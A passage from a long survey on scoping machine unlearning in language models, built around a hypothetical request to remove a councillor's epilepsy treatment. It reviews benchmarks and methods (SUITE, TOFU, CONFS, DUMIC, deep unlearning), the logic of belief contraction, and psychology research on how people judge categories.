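With SUITE's training data, GradDiff left fewer facts in the model and nearly doubled its accuracy on the retain questions. PDU and both versions of JensUn also improved on both measures. NPO removed far more knowledge of the disaster, but accuracy on the retain questions fell by a point. With RMU, every fact could still be drawn out by at least one question, and direct and indirect questions together still drew out 68%.

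Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the fuller data trains models on reverse questions and the test includes them. The share of facts that reverse questions recovered from NPO's model fell from 92% to 0%. With direct and indirect questions, the share fell only from 28% to 12% for NPO and from 24% to 20% for PDU. Peleg and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on the Challenger topic, which may make these results look better than they otherwise would.

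A further experiment by Peleg and colleagues isolates the boundary better. During training, each retain question is paired with a forget question of the same form, so the model has to tell them apart by content. When the researchers broke up the pairs, the share of known facts rose from 4% to 40% for GradDiff, from 36% to 72% for PDU and from 12% to 28% for NPO. CURaTE's embedder likewise depended on similar-looking questions with different answers. The examples just outside the scope affect what a model forgets as well as what it keeps.

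Tier 0 was still the hardest to preserve. Peleg and colleagues had three models unlearn all four topics, one after another. After unlearning with JensUn++, the standard questions could recover only 3% of the facts, and questions in French or Spanish and role-playing prompts added at most one percentage point. But accuracy on tier 0 fell by between 2.7 and 9.4 points, and by 16 points when the Ministral model unlearned all four topics at once. One unlearned model refused to answer a question about what material covered the Challenger's nose cap, a fact unrelated to the accident.

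Later training can also undo some of the forgetting. After Ministral had unlearned using JensUn++ on all four topics together, further training on the retain questions alone raised the share of those facts it recalled from none to 23%. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similarity in sentence form, as well as topic, affects whether forgetting lasts through later training.

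### Requests that miss what the model knows

Peleg and colleagues could check what their models had learned before choosing what to remove. Someone like Ruiz can't do that, so she may leave out things the model has memorised and ask to remove things it never learned. Kim and colleagues tested both mistakes with TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They chose 20 authors and sorted 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model had learned the answers to the first group, and the request included them. The request left out the second group, which the model had also learned, and included the third, which it had not.

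They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent and measured the average probability that the model gave to the right answer:

| Facts tested | Before | After a request for learned facts only | After a request that adds unlearned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

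In the middle column, removal damaged the omitted facts about the 20 authors hardly more than facts about other authors. If a model behaves this way with Ruiz, a request that names only her epilepsy will leave the ward facts almost as intact as anything else it knows.

The last column shows the effect of listing extra details as a precaution. The requested facts became only slightly less likely, but the answers about other authors deteriorated much more. Kim and colleagues trace this to the gradients. The gradient of a memorised fact overlaps little with those of unrelated answers. If the model never learned a fact, the algorithm has no particular memory to target, and the gradient overlaps broadly with those of answers the model should keep.

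These results seem to conflict with SUITE, where the facts closest to the target were damaged most. One difference is that the model learned about TOFU's fictional authors from a set of similar questions and answers, whereas many texts mention the Challenger and its final flight together. Facts about a real person may therefore be more closely connected than facts about a fictional author in TOFU. Kim and colleagues also used plain gradient ascent in this experiment, without a retain set to limit the damage.

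Their remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It questions the model about a person, splits the reply into single claims, asks follow-up questions and discards claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently. A false claim stays in the set if the model repeats it, because users would see it too. When Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent on this set, the loss on the retain set rose by 0.11, compared with 3.53 for a simpler set made by prompting a model for everything it could recall. In the simpler set, 91% of the items were outside what the model had learned, and with CONFS 54% still were.

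CONFS also replaces one choice of scope with another. It starts from a person's name and collects whatever the model can generate about them, so for Ruiz it would add her election to the forget set along with her treatment. A developer would have to compare the list with her request and cross out anything she didn't ask to have removed.

### When connections protect a fact and when they expose it

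People often assume that a well-connected fact is harder to remove, because so many other facts lead back to it. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that this depends on the method. They drew one network of the people, places and things in the Harry Potter books, and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010. Two items are linked if they appear together in the source texts. Each question then gets a score:

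score = Σ *f*(*n*) × 0.85^*h*(*n*)

The sum covers every item *n* named in the question. *f*(*n*) is the number of times the item is named, and *h*(*n*) is the number of links between it and the nearest of a few central figures. A question that names Harry and a minor character two links away scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72.

Shah and colleagues tested four models with 1,200 questions in each domain. Before unlearning, the models answered questions with higher scores correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning with WHP, which trains the model to replace target answers with generic ones, the correlation was still positive but weaker, between 0.16 and 0.33. After GA+KL, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, the correlation was negative for every model in both domains, between −0.14 and −0.25.

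Shah and colleagues suggest that shared parameters may explain the reversal. Each step of gradient ascent pushes against many target facts at once. If a fact's gradient overlaps with those of forty others in the forget set, the steps aimed at those forty also weaken it somewhat, while an isolated fact is weakened mainly by the steps aimed at it. The connections that used to help the model recall the fact would then make it more vulnerable.

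To test whether the score itself affected accuracy, Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to name more of the linked items, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. Correct answers rose from 11% to 69% after WHP but fell from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Rewriting questions to name fewer of the items reversed both effects. They take these results as evidence that unlearning changes the structure of the model's knowledge. But the score depends on the wording of the question, and extra names may trigger the suppression, as "Challenger" did with RMU. The correlations after GA+KL are also weak, since even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

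Still, the reversal shows that a model has no single standard of sameness that every method reveals. The same network of facts can hinder one algorithm and allow damage to spread under another.

### Questions on both sides of the line

Real questions don't always fall into either what a model should forget or what it should keep. In an example from Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a user asks a model that has unlearned bioweapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but it is made of botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear what a well-unlearned model should answer.

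Hu and colleagues' benchmark, BLUR, includes a simpler kind of mixture, which joins a question the model should no longer answer to one it should. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror and then about a kingdom in a different series of novels. They measured how much the model's answer to the second question overlapped with the original model's answer. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the overlap was 0.31 when they asked the second question alone and 0.14 when they asked both together. In a similar test about famous people, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

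In both cases, the baseline was the original model's answer to the second question alone. Hu and colleagues report no score for the original model on the joined questions, so some of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once. In another test, which avoids this problem, they took ordinary multiple-choice questions and replaced one wrong option with a term from the bioweapons and cybersecurity texts that the models had unlearned. The right answer stayed the same, yet RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. The other methods lost less than a point or gained slightly. Here too, RMU reacted to a word regardless of what the question was about.

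Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for what they call knowledge holes, harmless questions to which a model gave good answers before unlearning and bad ones afterwards. For one set of tests, they took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions around them. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. No answer from the original models scored 1, but 32% to 75% did after unlearning, depending on the method. One model could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to other sciences, though its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 0.585 to 0.574.

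Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for failures further away. Between 82% and 99% of the questions in the resulting sets got the lowest score, but the search had kept questions because they produced failures, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter such a failure.

Whether a failure counts as a hole also depends on what counts as the same knowledge. Ko and colleagues used a language model to decide which questions the texts in the forget set could help answer, and excluded those questions. For RMU, whose forget set came from biology papers, this filter and a check for badly formed questions left 105 of 1,000 keyword questions. A stricter definition of overlap would have kept more of them and might have produced a different failure rate.

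### An error to correct or a limit to accept

A developer could treat all this collateral damage as error, on the grounds that the request sets the scope and a model's associations should not change it. This is clearly right where the damage depends on the method. A capital *C* should not determine whether a model can talk about cars. The damage to questions of similar form also depended on the method. GradDiff cut accuracy on them to 6%, while RMU, with the same model and data, left it at 34%. Better training data then reversed much of the damage from GradDiff.

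Other results make the associations look more like evidence of which boundaries a developer can achieve. Every method in the table damaged tier 0 when trained on the older data, and even the best method usually lost some of tier 0 when trained on data that marked the boundary. Closeness in meaning can also predict the damage. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) used separate language models to rank concepts by closeness to the target in image generators, and found that the closer concepts tended to be damaged more. When a generator unlearned Mickey Mouse, for example, its pictures of Donald Duck and Goofy were among the most affected.

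Ko and colleagues tried to repair one unlearned model by retraining it on the holes they had found. One version of the training removed all the lowest-scoring answers to the keyword questions, but 10% of the model's answers to the harmful prompts became harmful again. With another version, 90% did. They also tried adding the holes to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful answers at zero, but each new search found more holes. Over three rounds, the share of keyword questions with the lowest score went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and 27.6%.

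These limits apply to changing a model that already has the knowledge. A model that never saw the texts about the disaster could still learn the date of the Challenger's first flight from other texts, so the narrow boundary is possible in principle, but current methods that start from a trained model may not be able to achieve it. Ko and colleagues also tried their repairs with only one unlearning method, and the gap between 10% and 90% suggests the details of a repair matter a great deal.

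The associations are therefore most useful for estimating what other knowledge a removal will damage. A developer can set the scope based on the request, then test the neighbouring knowledge after trying each of several methods. If only one method destroys it, the developer should use another. If they all do, the person who asked for the removal and the people who use the model have a real loss to weigh. The developer should not move the boundary to fit the result. Someone who reclassified the shuttle's first flight as part of the disaster could report less over-forgetting, but the model still could not give the date of that flight.

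## Sameness by inference

Programs that compare texts by resemblance tend to rate Tom Hale's treatment as closer to the target than the ward facts are. Another standard counts a fact as still present if it follows from what remains, regardless of resemblance. By this standard, a model that no longer states Ruiz's diagnosis but still gives both ward facts has not forgotten the diagnosis, because a reader can work it out from the two together.

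The test has to apply to everything that remains, since neither ward fact implies the diagnosis by itself. If the model fails, the developer learns that something else must go, but not what. The conclusion about Ruiz depends on three sentences, and people usually leave the last one unsaid:

- The stay: Ruiz spent March 2019 on ward 6.
- The speciality: ward 6 treats only epilepsy.
- The rule: every patient on a ward receives treatment for what that ward treats.

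Removing any one of them blocks the conclusion, so logic doesn't determine which one to remove. Ruiz would want the developer to remove the stay. Removing the speciality would deprive patients of useful information, and removing the rule would make the model get ordinary questions about hospitals wrong.

### What belief contraction leaves open

Belief contraction is logicians' name for the general problem of giving up a belief that one's other beliefs imply. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) set out what became the standard theory. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a similar problem arises if a legislature repeals a provision that others still imply.

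Let *A* be a set of sentences and *p* the sentence to give up. A remainder is a subset of *A* that does not imply *p*, but would imply it if one put back any other sentence from *A*. The remainder set, written *A*⊥*p*, contains all of these. Ruiz's three sentences have eight subsets. The full set implies the diagnosis, so it is not a remainder. The empty set and the single sentences are too small, since one can add a sentence to any of them without implying the diagnosis. That leaves the three pairs:

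{stay, speciality}, {stay, rule}, {speciality, rule}

A selection function *γ* then picks one or more remainders as the best, and the contraction keeps only the sentences that all the chosen remainders share:

*A* ÷ *p* = ⋂ *γ*(*A*⊥*p*)

This is partial meet contraction. If *γ* picks only {speciality, rule}, the developer removes the stay. If it picks both pairs that contain the rule, the developer keeps the rule and removes both ward facts. If it picks all three pairs, the developer removes everything. Each of the seven possible selections gives a different result, but all block the diagnosis.

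Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also proved that, for sets that contain everything their members imply, partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six conditions. For example, the operation must remove *p* (unless *p* is a logical truth), add nothing, and treat logically equivalent sentences alike. The six conditions give no reason to prefer one selection to another.

Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. One belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and people should give up the less entrenched one first. Laws of nature usually outrank single facts because they explain more. By this ranking, the developer would probably give up Ruiz's stay and keep the speciality and the rule, as she would want. But the ranking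 doesn't measure privacy. If her absence in March explained why the council lost an important vote, a historian might find the stay more useful than the speciality of one ward.

### Getting everything back

The most disputed of the six conditions is Recovery:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

Here *K* contains everything that follows from its members, and + means adding a sentence and whatever then follows. Under Recovery, people who give up *p* and later accept it again must regain all their old beliefs. That seems right for someone who briefly doubts that there is a dollar in their pocket, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where it seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. By Recovery, the reader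 must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter.

Recovery would be a bad condition to impose on the removal of private facts. It requires that whenever removing *p* from *K* also removes a sentence *q*, the sentence "if *p*, then *q*" stays in *K*. A developer who removed Ruiz's diagnosis and her stay would have to keep "If Ruiz was treated for epilepsy in 2019, she spent March 2019 on ward 6". A user who already knew the diagnosis could then infer where she stayed.

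A belief base, which lists only the beliefs that someone holds independently, avoids this. If the developer keeps the speciality and the rule, and someone then adds the diagnosis, the stay does not return, because Ruiz could have had her treatment elsewhere. But the outcome depends on the base's contents. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms Smith, a Liberal politician, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob expects Smith's vote because he believes she will vote for the proposal if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith's vote and Bob doesn't. Nobody can determine such a base from a model's parameters, and two models that answer every question alike could still need different removals.

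### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied the inferential standard to language models. In their example, a model should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, a reader can deduce the forgotten fact. Let *K* be the facts the model knows, *R* a list of rules and *U* the facts that a method removes. The method deeply unlearns a fact *k* if

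*k* ∉ Ω(*K* ∖ *U*, *R*)

where Ω gives everything that follows from the remaining facts by the rules. *U* is minimal if putting back any part of it would make *k* deducible again. What stays is then a remainder, so the choice among remainders comes back as a choice among minimal sets. For more than half of the facts in their data, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, wrote 48 rules about families, and trained four models on the facts. They then had each model unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time, and scored the results on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. If that set has five facts and the method removed four of them, recall is 0.8. Accuracy is the share of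 all facts outside that set that the model kept.

None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept 77% of the other facts once recall reached 0.8, a large loss for removing one fact. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so the loss came from removing the facts that support it. Family facts were also damaged more than biographical ones, as expected if damage spreads to related knowledge.

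A method gets full recall if it removes any minimal set. In the Ruiz case, a method that removed the speciality of ward 6 along with the diagnosis would score as well as one that removed her stay. It could not remove the rule, because Wu and colleagues keep the rules fixed. Their rules also don't always hold. In a real family, a husband's child may not be his wife's child, so the deduction about Camila could be wrong.

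### Cutting the paths to a fact

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice with a method called DUMIC. DUMIC first questions a model and examines its internal activity to find chains of facts that connect the subject of a target fact to its object. For example, Arthur Weasley is the father of both Ron and Ginny, which shows that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Another language model discards chains that don't support the target. DUMIC then finds the set of facts that breaks every remaining chain and in which the original model has the least total confidence.

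Kernel contraction, a method from logic, is a close counterpart to DUMIC. It removes at least one sentence from every minimal set that implies the target. DUMIC also weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, but that weight is a proxy for what people would lose if the fact were removed. If a model is 90% confident of Ruiz's stay and 60% confident of the ward's speciality, DUMIC removes the speciality. A developer could instead weight each fact by how much people need it, and the same algorithm would then remove the stay.

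Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, using two open models and five unlearning methods. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain set. The path score is 0 if the model is as confident of the supporting facts as before, and 1 if every chain has a fact that the model now gets wrong. The other columns show the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered as before.

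| Forget set | Number of facts | Path score, Qwen3.5-27B | Neighbours unchanged, Qwen | Path score, Gemma4-31B | Neighbours unchanged, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and the facts DUMIC chose | 236 (Qwen), 232 (Gemma) | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 616 (Qwen), 639 (Gemma) | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

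Removing all the supporting facts erased nearly all of Gemma's knowledge of the neighbouring facts, and removing a smaller set avoided most of that damage. But part of DUMIC's gain in path score came from using more training examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only forget set to 236 examples, its path score rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about half of DUMIC's improvement. The path score also measures the model's confidence in supporting facts, which DUMIC trains it to lose, rather than whether a reader can still infer the target.

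### Leaks that paraphrases miss

The case for an inferential standard is strongest when a model passes every paraphrase test but still reveals the fact. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) presents a benchmark built from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and ConceptNet, a collection of commonsense relations. For each forgotten fact, the benchmark includes direct questions, paraphrases, inverse questions that give the answer and ask for the subject, and questions that require two or three linked facts. A score of 1 means that the model's response contained none of the words in the correct answer.

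NPO on Llama-3-8B scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.595 on paraphrases, so adding paraphrases would hardly have changed an evaluator's conclusion. It scored 0.406 on linked facts and only 0.209 on inverse questions. Indirect and reverse questions exposed similar gaps in SUITE. Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, scored 1.000 on direct questions, paraphrases and linked facts, and 0.725 on inverse questions.

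Those scores measure only the model's own answers. NEDS deliberately preserves up to ten related facts for each target, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a reader could combine them to recover the target. A model could fail a question that requires both ward facts and still give each one to a journalist who asked for them separately.

The measured effect of unlearning also depends on the logical form of the inference. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions in six logical forms and measured how far a model's accuracy on each fell after unlearning. Two of the forms were chains (if *A* implies *B* and *B* implies *C*, then *A* implies *C*) and modus tollens (if *A* implies *B* and *B* is false, then *A* is false). With the task vector method, which subtracts the parameter changes that come from training on the target, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell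 by 63.5% on chains but only 27.6% on modus tollens. With gradient ascent on the same model, accuracy fell slightly more on modus tollens (88.6%) than on chains (82.8%). An evaluator who tests only chains can therefore overestimate the effect of the task vector method without making the same mistake about gradient ascent.

When a question requires combining facts, a wrong answer is weaker evidence of forgetting than a right answer is of a leak. Qian and colleagues ask on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. A model that has forgotten his citizenship will fail, but so will one that has forgotten where France is or can no longer combine the two facts. Deep unlearning deals with facts that imply the target, whereas "Europe" follows from the target but does not imply it. A developer has to decide whether the scope of unlearning includes consequences of the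 target as well as facts that support it.

### Whose reasoning counts

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, make the reasoner part of the definition. Let *G* be the facts a model still holds, each with the model's confidence in it. The model has unlearned a target *t* if

*f*(*G*, *t*) ≤ *θ*

where *f* is a judge who estimates how strongly *G* supports *t*, and *θ* is the most support that the developer will tolerate. The judge may be a human expert or a strong language model that Wei and colleagues check against human experts. A model can therefore pass with one judge and fail with a better one, although nothing in the model has changed.

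The extreme case is the perfect reasoner of belief contraction, who believes everything their beliefs imply. They know the factors of every number as soon as they know the rules of arithmetic. A developer could not remove the factors of a particular number from this reasoner without damaging their knowledge of arithmetic, even if everyone else would need centuries to find those factors.

What readers already know matters as much as their skill. If a hospital's website lists each ward's speciality, removing that information from the model won't stop someone who has seen the website from making the inference. A patient's stay on a ward may be much harder to find elsewhere. That is a good reason to remove the stay, but it depends on facts about readers and websites that are in neither the request nor the model.

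Uncertain inferences can still reveal information. Wei and colleagues give the example of a reader who might identify a company's chief executive from mentions of someone overseeing operations, attending board meetings and signing executive decisions. They found that even related facts in which a model had low confidence could seriously weaken unlearning.

Invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose that 1% of councillors have had treatment for epilepsy. A reader learns that Ruiz gave up driving in 2019, which is 10 times as likely if she had such treatment as if she didn't. The reader also learns that she missed her meetings in March (3 times as likely) and that she donated to an epilepsy charity (10 times as likely). If these clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds:

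(1/99) × 10 × 3 × 10 ≈ 3.03

Odds of 3.03 to 1 are a probability of 75%. None of the clues is a medical record, and one is the attendance record of an elected official. Removing either the driving or the donation lowers the probability to 23%, which is enough if the developer tolerates 50%, but a developer that tolerates only 20% has to remove two of the three clues. With a low enough threshold and a patient reader, almost anything about Ruiz's life in 2019 could be subject to removal.

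Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* why such numbers are hard to obtain for real facts. In their example, a model learns that a new species is a vertebrate, and someone must then estimate how likely the species is to be venomous. Few people know, experts may disagree, and averaging their estimates can hide the disagreement. The right answer also depends on background beliefs. Someone who thinks that ward 6 often takes overflow patients from other wards should draw a weaker conclusion from Ruiz's stay.

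Denying a fact doesn't settle what is true instead. Hase and colleagues point out that if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many other possible homes and little reason to prefer one. A developer who only wants a model to lose a fact can avoid this problem, because contraction removes a belief without requiring a replacement. But Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have a single set of beliefs to contract. A model trained on the writing of many people may instead imitate different people's beliefs in different contexts.

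Models also make mistakes when someone withdraws a reason in conversation. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. When that candidate also had the highest score, the answer should have stayed the same, but accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. Asking for a brief explanation raised it to 74.5%. When the answer should have changed, accuracy was 93.1%. Park and colleagues changed no parameters, so the result doesn't show what unlearning does, but it suggests that a model's answers are a poor guide to which conclusions still have support.

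### Where to stop

Developers need some limit on which inferences count, and researchers have proposed several. Wu and colleagues count only deductions made with their 48 rules. This makes the scope exact and the test repeatable, but someone has to write the rules, and a reader may reason with rules that aren't on the list.

Another limit is the number of steps. Wei and colleagues follow chains only up to a fixed length. Dahal and colleagues search three links out from a forgotten fact and leave whatever they reach out of the set of facts the model should keep. Limiting the steps is reasonable because readers are most likely to follow short chains, but the number of steps depends on how someone has recorded the facts. If a database lists ward 6 under epilepsy, Ruiz connects to epilepsy in two links. If it instead lists the ward under a unit, the unit under a department and the department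 as treating only epilepsy, the chain has four links and exceeds a limit of three, even though the reader learns the same thing.

A limit on search effort has a similar weakness, because a developer who cuts every chain found so far can't promise that nobody will find another. On Gemma, Wang and colleagues found 828 valid chains from the model's answers alone and 1,376 by also examining its internal activity. A search of their reference map of the books found 2,794.

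Under minimal deletion, the developer removes no more than the chosen test requires. This limits the damage to the model, not what can be inferred. It rules out removing both ward facts when removing one would be enough, but it doesn't determine whether to remove the stay or the speciality, since either deletion is minimal. With the three clues and a tolerance of 50%, it also leaves open whether to remove the fact that Ruiz gave up driving or the fact that she donated to a charity.

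## Sameness decided by human judges

A developer can use logic to work out that either Ruiz's stay or the ward's speciality must be removed, but someone has to choose which. Most people would find this easy, because they can see without a list of rules or a database of facts that her stay is private and the speciality isn't. A developer could let people decide what counts as the same knowledge, provided those people judge by something relevant and mostly agree.

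### Classifying by explanation

Many psychologists have held that people put a thing in the category whose members it most resembles. In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that people also rely on their theories of how the world works. Their best-known example is a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. Onlookers may conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, although nobody would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

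A reader who knows that ward 6 treats only epilepsy makes a similar connection between Ruiz's stay there and a diagnosis of epilepsy. The sentence about her stay doesn't resemble a diagnosis, but a diagnosis would explain the stay. Tversky's contrast model could produce this result only if someone had already put "suggests an illness" on the list of features it compares.

*Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (Thibaut and Dupont, 1997) describes a 1989 experiment in which Lance Rips compared how people classify an object with what they judge it to be similar to. Rips told people about a round object 3 inches across, halfway between a US quarter (about 1 inch) and the smallest pizza they could imagine (5 inches). He asked some people which of the two it was, and 63% chose the category that varies in size, such as pizzas. He asked others which it was more similar to,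 and 69% chose the category with a fixed size, such as quarters.

Both answers make sense. The law fixes the size of a quarter, so a 3-inch object can't be one. But the object is only 2 inches wider than a quarter, while most pizzas are more than 2 inches wider than the object.

Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found a weaker effect. They also tried a richer description, which added a typical feature of the fixed category, for instance that the object was silver. The table gives the share of people who chose the variable category:

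| Study | When classifying | When judging similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rips, size only | 63% | 31% |
| Smith and Sloman, size only | 67% | 50% |
| Smith and Sloman, size and a typical feature | 23% | 26% |

When people knew only the object's size, they still answered the similarity and classification questions differently, but they no longer found the object more similar to a quarter. When they also knew it was silver in colour, the difference disappeared, and most people classified a 3-inch object as a quarter. So people don't reliably apply a rule even when they have one.

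Thibaut and Dupont suspected that coins and pizzas were poor material for the test, and taught 22 students two categories of invented shapes. Each shape had four legs, which were always grouped as one apart from the other three in one category and as two pairs in the other. Many shapes also had an eye-catching top typical of one category. The students then saw shapes with the legs of one category and the top of the other. Of the 11 students who had never seen such a mixture, 10 classified by the legs and judged similarity by the top. The other 11 had seen one mixed shape in each category while learning, and only 2 of them used different features for the two judgments.

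Rips took his result to mean that classification and similarity are different mental processes. Thibaut and Dupont think they are one process that sometimes works on different features. On either view the question affects the answer, so a developer doesn't need to settle this. Reviewers asked how similar a text is to Ruiz's diagnosis may go by the word "epilepsy" and pick Tom Hale's treatment. Asking whether the text reveals her diagnosis gives them a rule to apply, though a striking word may still distract them, as the silver colour did. Two mixed examples were enough to change most students' similarity judgements, so it is worth showing reviewers a few texts that look like the target but fall outside the scope, and some that look nothing like it but fall within it.

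### How often people disagree

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) tested whether everyday categories have clear boundaries. Thirty Princeton students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then did so again in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and many changed their answer about bookends in the second session.

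Verheyen, White and Égré report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that, on average, the students departed from the majority's answer on 17% of the questions and changed their own answer on 12% after a month. James Hampton and colleagues got 19% and 10% when they repeated the study in 2006. These averages include many easy items. According to a summary quoted in the forum post *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people changed their minds 22% of the time on items of intermediate typicality and less than 3% of the time on the clearest ones.

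Disputes over scope are mostly about borderline items, so the higher figure is more relevant. If it held for removal requests, a reviewer who ruled on 100 borderline texts would rule differently on about 22 of them a month later. Nobody has shown that it does, and the students had no guideline, no stakes and no reason to remember their answers.

Verheyen and colleagues distinguish disagreement about which criteria define a category from disagreement about how fully something must meet them. Three people may disagree about whether chess and hiking are sports because one thinks a sport needs competition and the other two think it needs physical effort. Those two may still disagree about hiking, because only one of them finds it strenuous enough. In the formula for scope, the first dispute is about the respect *r* and the second is about the threshold *θ*.

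Psychologists had mostly assumed that when a person changes their answer about whether something belongs in a category, only their threshold for membership has moved. Verheyen and colleagues tested this by asking 60 students in Leuven the same 132 questions twice, about a month apart. The students changed 16% of their answers about fish, sports and tools, and 19% about looser categories such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items, among them goldfish and hammers, got the same answer from every student both times.

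A statistical model then estimated which of two criteria each student had used in each session. This is possible because someone who lowers a threshold accepts more items of every sort, while someone who switches criterion accepts different items. By this estimate, 73% of the students switched criterion for at least one of the six categories. For any single category, only 12% to 28% of the students who had given an inconsistent answer had switched. Most inconsistency may therefore come from moving thresholds or from chance. Verheyen and colleagues chose categories for which earlier studies had found two criteria, so switching may be rarer in other categories.

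The same distinction applies to reviewers of Ruiz's request. Suppose one reviewer wants to remove whatever makes her illness easier to guess, including her donation to an epilepsy charity. A second wants to remove only what comes from her medical record, and so keeps the donation. A third agrees with the first about what matters but keeps the donation because it seems too weak a clue. The second and third make the same decision for different reasons, which a tally would not show. To bring both into line with the first, a developer has to tell the second what the removal is for and the third how strong a clue must be.

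### Three trades and 48 trees

A 1997 study by Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran casts doubt on the view that experts can say conclusively and unanimously what kind of thing something is. *Explaining Expert Categorisation* attributes that view to thinkers such as the philosopher Hilary Putnam. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) explains how the 1997 study worked.

The 24 participants all worked with trees in the Chicago area. Five were taxonomists who taught and did research, nine were landscapers, and ten maintained trees in parks. Each received cards with the names of 48 local species and sorted them into as many groups as they liked, putting together the trees "that go together by nature". They then merged their groups into larger ones, split them into smaller ones, and explained what each group was. The researchers measured the distance between two trees for each person by counting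 the links between them in that person's hierarchy.

Botanical groups were the most common overall, and a statistical test found a broad consensus among the 24 participants. But the trades differed in the other kinds of groups they made. The taxonomists made no groups based on use, and their distances between trees had a correlation of 0.97 with those in scientific taxonomy. The landscapers made the most groups based on use, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers often set aside "weed trees", which have weak wood, make a mess and grow where nobody wants them.

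The trades also drew different conclusions from the same facts. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) asked the experts which of two new diseases would probably affect more other kinds of tree. In one problem, the first disease affected white pines and weeping willows, and the second affected two kinds of birch. People might expect a disease that strikes two very different trees to spread widely. The taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time, the landscapers 71% and the maintenance workers 27%.

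Most of the maintenance workers pointed out that birches are prone to disease and widely planted, so a disease of birches has many chances to spread. This reasoning wasn't a mistake, and Coley and colleagues stress that such problems have no obviously correct answer. They had found the same pattern with mammals. Students in Michigan preferred the varied pair 96% of the time, while Itzaj Maya in Guatemala, who know the local animals far better, preferred it 35% of the time and gave ecological reasons.

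A developer who picks a panel of experts therefore also picks some of the criteria they will use to compare things. For Ruiz's request, hospital archivists might group facts by the record they come from, privacy lawyers by whom they identify, and political reporters by whether they bear on her work as a councillor. A panel from any one of these professions might agree almost perfectly, but partly because of who was invited. Similarly, adding five more taxonomists would have raised the agreement about trees, even though weed trees would still have been a nuisance.

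Choosing judges whose profession fits the purpose of the removal helps, but it isn't enough, because experts apply different standards to different tasks. When Lynch and colleagues had the same 24 people rate how good an example of a tree each species was, the taxonomists gave lower ratings to weedy trees, although none of them had made a group of weed trees when sorting. The landscapers sorted partly by use but reasoned about disease much as the taxonomists did. A developer should test a panel on the question it will have to answer, since how its members classify things in general is a weaker guide.

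### Two annotators and a kappa of 0.81

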